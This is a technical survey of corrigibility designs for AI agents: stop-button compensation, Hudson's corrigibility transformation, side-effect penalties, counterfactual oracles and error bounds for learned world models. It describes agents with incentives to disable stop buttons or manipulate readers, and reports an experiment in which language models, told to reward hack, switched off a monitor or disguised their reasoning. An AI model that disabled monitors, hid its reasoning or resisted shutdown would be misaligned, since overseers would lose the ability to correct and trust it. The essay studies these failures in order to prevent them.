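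A second problem comes from how people act in the predicted future. To calculate the payment, the agent predicts the reward it would have received under the old reward function after people had tried to change it. In another version of Holtman's car factory, if people order electric cars and the factory is still making petrol cars three steps later, they break in and disable the petrol-car machines. Nobody needs to do this in the simulated real world, because the agent obeys the order. But the break-in does happen in the predicted future, where it reduces the reward used to calculate the payment. Delaying the order would delay the predicted break-in, so the agent lobbies after all when one lobbying action delays the order by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay is 1.0 step or more. The delivery robot that steered around people who might press its button had a similar incentive.

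Holtman also describes a side effect he calls "bureaucratic blindness". An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change will invest in things it is about to stop using. In one simulation, the agent interrupts production to build extra petrol-car machinery just before the switch to electric cars, and never uses it. In another, it skips maintenance on its electric-car machinery, which breaks beyond repair three steps after the switch. Holtman's remedy is a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's predicted value as an electric-car maker falls below a set level. This works in the simulation, where the agent has perfect knowledge. With a learned model, the remedy needs accuracy as well as consistency, because if L overestimates how long the machinery lasts, the agent will not predict the need for maintenance.

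### Rewarding an action as if the agent refused to stop

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, builds a goal that needs no compensation. The agent gets an explicit option to refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Each action thus has two parts: what the agent does, and whether it accepts or refuses any update that arrives meanwhile. Its reward for an action is

R(action, accept or refuse) = Q(action, refuse) + δ if it accepts

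Here Q is the predicted discounted total under the original goal, and δ is a small positive bonus. Both versions of an action earn the value of the version that refuses, and the version that accepts earns an extra δ. The agent receives this reward when it selects the action, before the action has any effect, and ignores later rewards. Long-term planning for the original goal enters only through Q.

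For the delivery robot, the four options come out like this:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight, refuse stops | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Drive straight, accept stops | 4.19 | 5.99 + δ |
| Disable the button, refuse stops | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Disable the button, accept stops | 5.40 | 5.40 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent has no reason to detour to the button that prevents the stop, because it can refuse the stop for free. The transformation then makes accepting the stop better than refusing it, while driving straight remains better than the detour.

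Hudson's main theorem covers every goal that doesn't itself place value on which goal the agent has. Under the theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions stay the same whether or not updates through the designated channel take effect. Up to the first update signal, the agent also does as well by the original goal's standard as an agent with that goal would. This second result assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. Hudson expects that people would cooperate more readily with a corrigible agent, which would violate the assumption but benefit the agent.

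According to a footnote, the transformation discourages preventing an update only if preventing it leaves the agent worse off. If preventing it makes no difference to the agent, the safe and unsafe actions score equally. Hudson therefore advises building the update channel so that disrupting it always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, which for the robot means keeping the button off its routes.

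The agent may also build other agents. Hudson extends the transformation to cover them by penalising any action that creates an agent without a corrigible goal. Hudson assumes the set of such actions is known and leaves its full definition to later work.

### How accurate the critic must be

Nobody can write down Q for a real warehouse, so Hudson proposes learning it with a *critic*, a second output of the network that chooses the actions, trained to predict their value. The critic's accuracy does not affect the choice between accepting and refusing. Both rows of the table use the same estimate, which cancels, so accepting scores exactly δ higher however wrong the estimate is. The same cancellation occurs in a payment whose two values come from one model.

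The choice between driving straight and disabling the button compares two different estimates, and there the errors matter. The true values are 5.99 and 5.40. In the worst case the critic underrates the direct route and overrates the detour, so the order is safe as long as each estimate is off by less than half the margin:

(5.99 − 5.40) / 2 ≈ 0.29

An error on only one of the two actions can be twice as large. An error that shifts both estimates by the same amount does no harm, so a critic that overrates every route by 2 still ranks the routes correctly.

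The allowance of 0.29 per action is specific to this starting point. At 20 steps from the goal, the margin is 0.35 and the allowance falls to 0.17. At 40 steps, the allowance is 0.06. If disabling the button took 5 extra steps instead of 2, the robot could tolerate an error of 0.68 per action at its usual starting point. If disabling it took no extra steps, no critic would be accurate enough, which illustrates the point in Hudson's footnote numerically.

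The critic is also more likely to favour tampering when there are more ways to do it. Suppose its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a single detour disables the button, the chance that the critic ranks it above the direct route is about 2 per cent. If there are 50 such detours that each add two steps, the chance that it ranks at least one above the direct route is about 27 per cent. Hudson motivates the transformation with this kind of world, where designers can't list all the ways to block an update. The theorem covers unlisted ways as long as Q is exact, but a learned critic has to rank every one of them correctly.

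The critic's most likely error is to estimate Q from runs in which the robot was stopped. Q is the value of an action *when the agent refuses to stop*, but a well-trained agent hardly ever refuses. Hudson notes that accepting and refusing lead to the same results when no signal arrives, so the critic can learn from either. That covers the 70 per cent of runs in which nobody presses the button. In the rest, the robot is stopped and earns nothing. If the critic treats those zeros as the value of refusing, it estimates the direct route at 4.19 instead of the correct 5.99, and the robot takes the detour. If it makes this mistake in only some of the stopped runs, the robot takes the detour once that share exceeds 32.5 per cent, the same limit as before.

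### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in a grid modelled on the off-switch gridworld. On the way to the goal, the agent crosses two tiles that each shut it down 90 per cent of the time. Only one tile is the designated channel for shutdowns, and each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable only the other tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89 per cent of tests, close to the tile's 90 per cent shutdown rate. Agents with the ordinary goal did so in 6 per cent.

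Simpler fixes fell short in the other comparisons. Agents given a large bonus for being shut down accepted shutdown only 9 per cent of the time. Agents that Hudson built without the ability to refuse never accepted a shutdown in this test, and they disabled the designated channel in 62.5 per cent of runs. When both tiles were switched off from the start, the transformed agents reached the goal every time.

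In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain pieces could trigger an update to a new policy. Agents with the transformed goal ended up updated 95 per cent of the time when fruit was scarce, compared with 74 per cent for agents with a large bonus for updates. The two did about equally well when fruit was plentiful.

These agents learned their critics, so a learned Q can be good enough in a small world. But Hudson tested the shutdown agents in the same four versions of the grid they had trained in, and did not report the size of the critic's errors. The results therefore do not show how much error the method tolerates, or how a critic performs in environments it was not trained in.

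In the third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) 64 coding problems whose tests nobody can pass by following the specification. Hudson prompted the models to pass anyway by exploiting the tests, which is called *reward hacking*, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected this intention. In two of the three set-ups, a model could switch the monitor off by writing one line to a settings file.

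| | No off switch | Off switch | Off switch and transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Reward hacked | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The fall from 73.4 to 1.0 per cent is large, but the experiment tests little of the theory. It involved no critic, no value Q and no training. The models received the transformed goal as an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that obeyed that last clause would produce the same result. Results also varied widely between models. GLM-5-Turbo disabled the monitor every time it had the option, and GPT-OSS-120B did so about a third of the time, partly because it often refused the task. Kimi-K2.5 accounted for nearly all the disguised reasoning. Hudson expects that applying the transformation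 in training would make it more robust, but has not yet tested this.

Reward hacking stayed at about 92 per cent, as expected from the theorem. The transformation keeps the original goal and changes only how the agent treats interference with it. An agent with a bad goal therefore keeps pursuing it until someone uses the channel.

### Charging for side effects

The third design tries to limit damage in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

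reward for the task − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is a state to compare with, d measures how far the actual state falls short of it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to produce an agent that walks around a vase to save it but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. A moderate β does this, because a short detour loses little reward and giving up on the omelette loses a lot.

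If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached once the customer has eaten it. A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that incentive but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. The paper's method therefore compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that falls two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the method continues both futures with the agent standing still and compares them at every step.

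They compare two ways of measuring the damage. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state and asks how much harder the action has made it to get there:

d = average over all states s of max( R(baseline → s) − R(actual → s), 0 )

R is close to 1 if the agent can reach s quickly and 0 if it can't reach it at all. *Attainable utility*, which Turner and colleagues developed from this, replaces the states with a set of other reward functions and asks how much the action changes what the agent could earn under each:

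d = average over reward functions r of | Vᵣ(baseline) − Vᵣ(actual) |

Both measures avoided the bad incentives in the paper's gridworlds when combined with the one-step baseline. The paper calls these environments simplistic and the results a proof of concept.

### When the model expects the damage anyway

In this example, whose numbers are also constructed, a vase stands on the delivery robot's direct route. Driving around it takes 2 extra steps, which lowers the robot's score by 0.58. The penalty for breaking the vase is 2, so the robot drives around it. Now suppose L wrongly assigns probability b to the vase being about to fall by itself. Breaking it then makes less difference to the predicted future, and the penalty shrinks to 2 × (1 − b). Once b is above 0.71, the robot drives through the vase.

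As with Holtman's compensation terms, one model predicts both futures here, so errors that affect both equally cancel. This is harmless for a compensation term, which is meant to make two futures equal in value. But a penalty depends on the model predicting the difference between two futures, so an error that hides the difference removes the protection. If L omits the vase, the vase is missing from both futures and breaking it incurs no penalty. The counterfactual collapse that Zhou and Zhang describe is worse, because a model that predicts the same future for every action gives every action a penalty of zero, though a compensation term could still work with such a model.

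A single false prediction can also undermine relative reachability, because R is the value of the *best* plan for reaching a state. If L wrongly predicts that the robot can mend a vase, say by pushing the pieces together, then every state with an intact vase still looks reachable after the robot breaks the vase, even if L's predictions about every other way of mending it are correct.

### Why random errors make the robot too cautious

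Errors in L can also make the penalty too large. If a harmless step leaves the robot able to earn exactly as much under every other reward function as it could by standing still, the true penalty is zero. But if each learned value has a random error with standard deviation σ, the two values will differ, and their absolute difference will be a positive penalty. For independent, normally distributed errors, this penalty averages about 1.13σ. Using more reward functions does not reduce this average, because the formula takes the absolute value before it averages.

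Standing still incurs none of this penalty, because the comparison is then between a state and itself. With β at 1, the expected penalties over the ten steps to the goal total 8.6σ after discounting, while the reward is worth 5.99. So when σ is above 0.70, the robot does best by never leaving its starting point. The designers can lower β to make the robot move, but that reduces the penalty for real damage in the same proportion. Below a β of about 0.29, the robot drives through the vase even with a perfect model.

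Relative reachability counts only losses, which halves the effect of random error to about 0.56σ. But if the designers apply that rule to attainable utility, the measure ignores any gain in what the robot can achieve, including the gain from disabling its stop button. Relative reachability would still count the loss of every state in which the button works, provided L correctly predicts that the robot can't repair the button.

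## Finding out what data can confirm about the hypothetical world

Before relying on any of these designs, an operator will want to compare L with data, which helps with some questions but not others. An experiment can show how often people press the stop button when the robot takes the north aisle, but not whether this morning's press would also have happened if the robot had taken the south aisle.

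### Three levels of causal question

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, divide causal questions into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Medical example | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? | How often do people stop the robot on its runs through the north aisle? |
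| Doing | Will aspirin cure my headache? | How often would they stop it if the operators sent it through the north aisle? |
| Imagining | Was it the aspirin that cured my headache? | Someone stopped it in the north aisle this morning. Would they have done so in the south aisle? |

The same mechanisms produce the answers at all three levels. Each mechanism computes one variable from other variables and from unobserved background factors, such as a worker's mood. Anyone who knew all the mechanisms could calculate every answer, but people usually have only the data that the mechanisms produce. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all systems, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open. More data of the same kind or more computing power does not help. Partial knowledge of the mechanisms, such as a diagram of which variables influence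 which, can help.

A warehouse record can easily mislead someone who uses it to predict the effect of an action. Suppose that half the shifts are busy, and that people stop the robot on 50 per cent of runs in busy shifts and 10 per cent in quiet ones, whichever aisle it takes. (These numbers are invented, and average the usual 30 per cent.) A dispatcher sends the robot north on 90 per cent of quiet runs but only 10 per cent of busy ones. The record will then show stops on 14 per cent of northern runs and 46 per cent of southern runs. If L has no information about how busy a shift is, it will predict that going north avoids most stops, although the choice of aisle makes no difference. The operators can correct this by picking the aisle at random for a while, so that both aisles get the same mix of shifts.

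An experiment also has to include the action in question. Hudson's critic would need a robot to drive on after its button is pressed, but a robot with a working button never does this. Rare events cause a similar difficulty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed body of training data. If a fault occurs on one run in 10,000, a record of 10,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. Still, a patient operator could overcome these practical obstacles with more or better experiments.

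### A coin that no experiment can settle

Experiments can show what happens when a robot takes an action, but they can't show what would have happened in the same run if it had acted differently. In one example, someone flips a fair coin before each run, and the operators never see it. Under one rule, a supervisor watches the robot on camera and presses the button if the coin lands heads. Under the other, a worker stands to the north for heads and to the south for tails, and presses the button if the robot comes past.

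| Coin | Robot's aisle | Supervisor on camera | Worker in an aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | North | Press | Press |
| Tails | North | No press | No press |
| Heads | South | Press | No press |
| Tails | South | No press | Press |

Let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the outcome be 1 for a press. The supervisor's rule is "outcome = U". The worker's rule is "outcome = U, flipped if the robot goes south". Both rules produce a press on half of the northern runs and half of the southern ones, so the operators could randomise the aisle for years without telling the rules apart. But on every run, the rules give opposite answers about what would have happened in the other aisle. After a press in the north aisle, for example, the supervisor's rule implies that there would have been a press in the south aisle too, and the worker's rule implies that there wouldn't. The operators could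 look for a worker in the aisle, but that would be evidence about the mechanism, and the table of routes and presses doesn't contain such evidence.

When people press on 30 per cent of runs in each aisle, the data are just as uninformative. After a northern press, the chance that there would have been a southern one could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The range narrows only when presses are common. If people press on 60 per cent of runs in each aisle, the two presses must coincide on at least 20 per cent of runs, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The chance is then at least 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. If people press on 90 per cent of runs in each aisle, the minimum rises to about 89 per cent.

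*Counterfactual World Models* proves the same limit for learned models, including generative models that fit the data perfectly. Such a model draws random noise and turns it into an outcome. To answer the question about this morning, one could work back from the observed outcome to its noise and reuse that noise with the other action. But training determines only how often each outcome follows each action, not how the noise values on southern runs correspond to those on northern runs. Swapping heads and tails only for southern runs changes none of the model's testable predictions, but it reverses the answer about this morning.

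*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers increasingly view world models as general-purpose simulators that can support counterfactual reasoning. A model can produce an answer to a counterfactual question about a single case, but if it learned only from ordinary records, the answer depends on a matching of cases that the records did not determine.

### What each design needs from the data

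Most of the safety designs avoid this problem because they use averages. Some parts of their guarantees need no data about the warehouse, because they concern only how L's predictions relate to one another.

| Claim | What has to be right | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A press has no effect in the edited planning world | L's predictions with the button down | None: the operator can query L |
| A compensating payment leaves no incentive | Agreement between two of L's values | None: the operator can compare them |
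| The edited robot has no indirect incentive to avoid people | How people react to the robot | Doing |
| Hudson's agent prefers the direct route to disabling the button | The ranking of the two routes when the agent refuses stops | Doing |
| A side-effect penalty matches the average damage | Average results of acting and of standing still | Doing |
| A penalty matches the damage the robot did on this run | What would have happened on this run if it had stood still | Imagining |
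| An inquiry correctly blames the robot for an accident | The same | Imagining |

The coin's ambiguity affects only the second of the two side-effect penalties in the table. Suppose passing trolleys knock over a vase on 30 per cent of runs, whether the robot drives past or stands still. The penalty for a broken vase is 2, as before. If the same trolleys would hit the vase either way, the robot causes no damage and the run-by-run penalty is zero. But the robot might instead hold up some trolleys and divert others, so that the vase falls only on runs when it would otherwise have survived. The robot then breaks a vase on 30 per cent of runs and saves one on another 30 per cent, and a penalty that counts only losses averages 0.6 per run.

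Every experiment would show the vase falling on 30 per cent of runs in both cases. Yet a detour that avoids the trolleys lowers the robot's reward by 0.58, so it is worthwhile if the penalty is 0.6 but not if it is zero. The robot's route therefore depends on an assumption that no record of runs can confirm. A designer can avoid this by comparing the average results of acting and standing still, but the penalty will then leave out damage that the robot offsets elsewhere.

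### Recovering one case from its outcome

*Counterfactual World Models* goes on to propose a way to answer some questions about single cases. The extra information comes from physics. When a hidden disturbance adds its own force to the effect of the action, the observed outcome reveals how much the disturbance contributed. The method reuses that contribution for the alternative action:

predicted outcome = observed outcome + L's prediction for the alternative − L's prediction for the action taken

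In a constructed example, the robot receives a command to drive 1.0 metre forward. L predicts 1.0 metre, but the robot moves only 0.9. If the command had been 0.6 metres instead, L alone would predict 0.6 metres, while the corrected prediction would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.5 metres. The corrected prediction is exactly right if the shortfall was caused by a slope that takes 0.1 metre off any movement.

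The single observed run fits a slope, but it also fits a worn motor that delivers 90 per cent of any command. With the worn motor, the robot would have moved 0.54 metres, so the corrected prediction is off by 0.04 metres and the prediction from L alone by 0.06. For a command to reverse by 1.0 metre, the correction makes the prediction worse. The robot would have moved back 0.9 metres, while L alone predicts 1.0 and the corrected prediction is 1.1.

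The corrected prediction can be wrong for two reasons. One is *interaction*, where the effect of changing the action depends on the disturbance, as it does with the worn motor. The other is error in L's predicted difference between the two actions. An error that shifts both of L's predictions equally cancels out, as it did in the compensating payment.

If the disturbance acts as a separate force, interaction builds up only as the robot's position changes, so it is small over a short step. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the correction misses a share of the disturbance's effect that shrinks with the square of the step's duration. Halving a short step therefore cuts the missed share to about a quarter. The paper also proves that no other method using the same kind of data can guarantee a faster rate for all such systems. The result doesn't specify how short a step has to be, because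 the constants differ from system to system.

The method also assumes that the recorded actions cover the alternative in question and that whoever chose them did not act on information that L lacks. An autopilot that steers by the same camera as the model meets this second condition, but a skipper who feels the current and steers against it does not. The step must not include a collision or push a motor to its limit. The model must also describe the scene in suitable quantities, such as positions rather than raw pixels, because moving an object changes the pixels at its edges abruptly.

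### How well the correction works

The paper tests the correction on images from simulators in which a hidden fault or push disturbs each action. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true alternative outcomes that the predictions explain. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a task of carrying liquid), ordinary world models scored 38 to 46 per cent without the correction and 86 to 96 per cent with it. A reference predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no access to the observed outcome scored only about 50 per cent, so using the outcome improved predictions more than perfecting the model would have. With outcomes from other events instead, the method scored 6 per cent or less, which confirms that the improvement came from information about the particular event.

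On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the corrected models reached 90 to 94 per cent, but only with sixteen times as much training data. The headline scores also rely on an extra component, trained on labelled states, that converts image features into physical quantities. Without that component in the correction step, the scores on the first four simulators were 73 to 94 per cent.

The failures were as large as the theory predicts. When the hidden fault scaled the command, as a worn motor does, the corrected models explained at most 11 per cent of the variation, compared with about 41 per cent for the uncorrected ones. When a robot might or might not touch a block, the correction predicted the block's movement less accurately than ignoring the outcome did, even with exact averages from the simulator.

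Ordinary data can reveal some cases where the correction will fail. For example, if outcomes vary more under large commands than under small ones, the fault probably scales the command. But the absence of such signs does not show that the correction will work, and this limit matters most for judging a guarantee. In the coin example, outcomes vary equally in both aisles, and the predicted difference between the aisles is zero, so the correction repeats the observed outcome. This is always right under the supervisor's rule but always wrong under the worker's rule, where its squared error is four times that of always guessing one half.

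Confirming that interaction is small therefore requires knowledge of how the disturbance enters, a trustworthy simulator, or a disturbance that lasts long enough to try both actions under it. The robot can drive over a slope in the warehouse floor twice, but a worker's decision to press the button usually doesn't last long enough to try both actions. That decision is also all-or-nothing and may depend on where the robot went, so it is a poor fit for a method built on smooth, separate forces. The correction could help establish where the robot would have rolled, but not whether someone would have stopped it.

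### Training on paired cases

If engineers have a simulator, they can obtain the missing information directly by running it twice with the same random events and different actions. Kim and colleagues train their model, which takes the observed step as an input, on such pairs. They prove that with enough pairs, and if the correct model is among the candidates, this training recovers the true answers for single cases. With M candidate models and N pairs, the expected error is at most

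(1 + ln M) / N

where the error is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a million candidates, about 1,500 pairs bring the bound below 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the random events are, because the model sees their result and doesn't have to predict them.

A simulator can replay a morning in the warehouse with the same worker in the same mood, but its programmer had to decide how the worker behaves. If the programmer wrote the supervisor's rule, the model will learn that rule with high accuracy, but the real warehouse may follow the worker's rule. Checking that the simulator produces the right share of presses in each aisle would not reveal such a mistake.

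Kim and colleagues also build a model without pairs. They train an ordinary generative world model on a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. For each recorded step, they infer the noise behind it and reuse that noise with another action. The new images largely kept the obstacles that had appeared in the recording, and the error in drawing them was about a quarter of the ordinary model's. Agents trained with these alternatives hit 3.8 per cent of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9 per cent for agents trained with the ordinary model, although results for the second group varied widely between training runs.

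According to the proof about relabelled noise, ordinary data cannot justify this procedure. It works here because the agent doesn't need the right answer for each case. It uses the alternatives only to judge whether an action did better or worse than others would have. Kim and colleagues prove that any set of mechanisms consistent with the game's transition probabilities gives the correct learning signal on average, and that a poor choice only makes the signal noisier. An accident inquiry needs the right answer about one event, so a good score in training isn't evidence that the same model can be used to assign blame.

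### An oracle that sometimes hides its answers

A designer can also make the hypothetical happen occasionally. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) do this for an *oracle*, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can gain by influencing its readers, since a prediction may come true because people believe it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle and so earn it the highest possible reward.

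Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the gain by separating the reward from the readers. Each answer has a small chance of an *erasure*. The two cases then go as follows:

- If an erasure occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true result and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.
- If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

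The oracle can earn reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by persuading readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. With a reward of −(F − o)², where F is the true result and o the answer, the best answer is the average of F over erasures. This average is a doing-level quantity, meaning that it describes the result of an intervention, and the erasures are a randomised experiment that measures it.

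Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If the prediction was public, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network learned only from erasures, when its prediction was hidden. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was predicting profits in a world where nobody had read the prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would instead have an incentive to predict 10.5 for that company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. The prediction would be perfectly accurate, but the oracle would have caused most of the rise in profit.

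We can't tell from published answers whether the oracle is right. Suppose warehouse managers ask how many parcels will be late next week. The oracle answers 40, the managers bring in extra staff, and 5 are late. The answer may still have been right about what would have happened if nobody had read it. This can be tested only when the answer is hidden, the result can be measured without the managers' involvement, and the oracle can't manipulate the automated scoring. For a question about whether a medical treatment works, someone must still try the treatment when the answer is hidden.

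The test also requires that people not seek another answer to an erased question. If the managers respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first will predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. The test then covers the wrong hypothetical world, even though the first oracle's answer stayed hidden.

### Hiding answers only in the planning world

Holtman builds an oracle that plans in a hypothetical world where people always see a blank screen, whatever it answers. The oracle picks the answer that best predicts what follows in that world and displays it on the real screen, so the managers still get every answer they ask for. In the planning world, the answer cannot affect the reward through its readers, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate them.

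The drawback is that the real record contains no blank screens. Holtman acknowledges that L therefore has to predict how people behave in a situation that never occurs naturally. He interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as exploration that fills this gap. He also suggests that, instead of erasures, L could use times when people got an answer to a different question, which revealed nothing about the present one. The record will include such times, and L could use them to predict what people do without the information.

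The substitute assumes that people react only to the information they receive. A manager who asked about staffing and got an answer about staffing will carry on, but one who asked about late parcels and sees a blank screen may call an engineer, delay a decision or consult someone else. If blank screens never occur, nobody knows how large this difference is. The incentive argument still holds, but the answers may be wrong for reasons we can't find in the record. The robot's planning world has the same gap. Unless operators sometimes disconnect the button on purpose, there is no record of how workers behave after a press that does nothing.

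### How many hidden answers are enough

Real erasures provide evidence, but slowly. Hiding 1 per cent of 1,000 answers yields 10 test cases on average, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. Suppose all 10 hidden answers turn out to be good enough by some standard fixed in advance. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

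r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, this is 26 per cent, so ten good answers in a row do not rule out an oracle that fails on a quarter of its questions.

| Hidden answers, no failures | Failure rate is below | Total answers if 1% are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 29,900 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299,500 |

For larger samples with no failures, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases. A single failure raises it. One failure in 10 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent, and getting the limit down to 1 per cent then takes about 470 cases instead of 299. The operators can collect cases faster by hiding more answers. Hiding 30 per cent of the 1,000 would give about 300 cases, but the managers would lose 300 answers.

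These figures are valid only if the managers choose at random which answers to hide. If they hid only answers they didn't need, the sample would consist of unimportant questions. The cases must also be independent, and the system must stay the same. After retraining, the old cases are evidence about a different oracle, so the count has to start again.

Even a random sample may provide little evidence about the questions that matter most. If one question in 100 is critical, hiding 1 per cent of answers tests a critical one only about once in 10,000 questions. An oracle that fails on every critical question and no others has an overall failure rate of 1 per cent, so there is a 90 per cent chance that 10 hidden answers include none of its failures. At that rate of hiding, the operators would need 100,000 answers to get 10 critical test cases. They could hide critical answers more often, but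 losing those answers would do people the most harm.

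## Calculating how far the guarantee weakens

Even if the operators confirm from data that L is close to S, they still need to know how a small error in each prediction affects a claim about a whole run. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has two standard calculations for this. One bounds the error in the probability of an event, such as harm, and the other bounds the error in the value of a policy. Both compare two worlds under the same policy. If the planning world has been edited, both worlds in the comparison must include the edit, because otherwise the deliberate difference would count as an error.

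### The probability of harm over a run

The *total variation distance* between two predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If L predicts a 97 per cent chance that the robot moves forward and a 3 per cent chance that it slips, and the true chances are 95 and 5 per cent, the distance is 0.02. The remaining 0.98 is the *overlap*, the probability that the two predictions share. Let e be the largest distance between L's prediction and the true chances, across all states and actions.

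Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap through a run. After one step, the two worlds share at least 1 − e of their probability. Each further step preserves at least 1 − e of what they still share, so after H steps the overlap is at least (1 − e)^H. The worlds can disagree only about the rest. If the state includes a marker that records whether harm has happened yet, the probability of harm within H steps therefore differs by at most

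1 − (1 − e)^H

With an e of 0.1 per cent, a certified 1 per cent chance of harm weakens like this:

| Steps in the run | Largest difference | True chance of harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 64.2% |

The bound is useless over 1,000 steps. The extra risk it allows for can also actually occur. If the real warehouse contains a hazard with a 0.1 per cent chance per step, and L omits it entirely, a certified risk of 1 per cent over 100 steps is really 10.4 per cent.

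To keep the true chance below 2 per cent, e must be no more than about 0.01 per cent over 100 steps and 0.001 per cent over 1,000. There is rarely enough data to show that e is this small. By the formula used for the oracle's hidden answers, it takes 2,995 tries without a failure to show that the chance of a failure is below 0.1 per cent, and in the warehouse those tries would cover only one action in one state.

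### The value of a policy

Let D be the largest gap, over all states, between a policy's value in S and its value in L, and let Rmax be the largest reward per step. Assume that the rewards in L are correct and that no reward is negative. Then no state can have a value greater than Rmax / (1 − γ).

A gap can arise in two ways. At most a share e of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and each such mistake costs at most Rmax / (1 − γ). Where the next state is the same, the values from there on can still differ by up to D. Both effects come one step later, so the discount factor applies to both:

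D ≤ γ × (e × Rmax / (1 − γ) + D)

Solving for D gives the *simulation lemma*:

D ≤ γ × e × Rmax / (1 − γ)²

Published versions of the formula differ by factors of two. Lobel and Parr measure the error by adding up the absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance, so their formula has an extra 2 in the denominator. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses total variation distance but has an extra 2 in the numerator, so its limit is twice as high for the same error in every state.

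For the robot, with an e of 0.1 per cent and a reward of 10, the lemma limits the error in each estimate to 3.8, far more than the margin of 0.58 between driving straight and disabling the button. But the lemma allows for a reward of 10 at every step, or up to 200 in total, and the robot earns 10 only once. Replacing 200 with 10 lowers the limit to 0.19. Each estimate can be off by 0.29, half the margin, before the order can change, so the edited robot is certain to drive straight as long as e is below about 0.15 per cent.

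The limit of 0.15 per cent on e is far stricter than the 32.5 per cent threshold for a remaining dependence, because the lemma has to cover errors that occur at every step and all push in the worst direction. A remaining dependence matters only when somebody presses the button. If e is above 0.15 per cent, the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still behave well.

For far-sighted agents the lemma stops making sense. With a discount factor of 0.999, rewards of at most 1 and an e of 1 per cent, it limits the error to 9,990, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr point out that the derivation lets a share e of the probability go wrong at every step until more than all of it is wrong. Following the overlap instead, they get a limit of

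1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − e))

for rewards of at most 1, and prove that no lower limit holds in general. In this example it comes to 909, which is at least possible, but still 91 per cent of the highest value any policy could have.

They also show that the best plan in L earns at most 2D less in S than the truly best plan. This limits lost reward but not tampering, because a robot that disables its button gains reward in the real warehouse, averaging 5.40 instead of 4.19.

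### Average error and unfamiliar states

Both calculations use the largest error in any state, but operators usually have an average error over past data instead. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of the simulation lemma that needs only an average, taken over the states and actions the policy will visit. An average over past data carries over only if the data cover those states and actions. If a situation makes up one recorded step in 1,000 but one planned step in 10, its errors count 100 times as much in the plan, and an average error of 0.1 per cent can become 10 per cent. If the situation is missing from the record, the past average doesn't limit the error there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with an additional term for how far the new policy departs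 from the one that collected the data.

An edited planning world creates this mismatch by design, since the planned robot drives on after a press and no recorded robot does.

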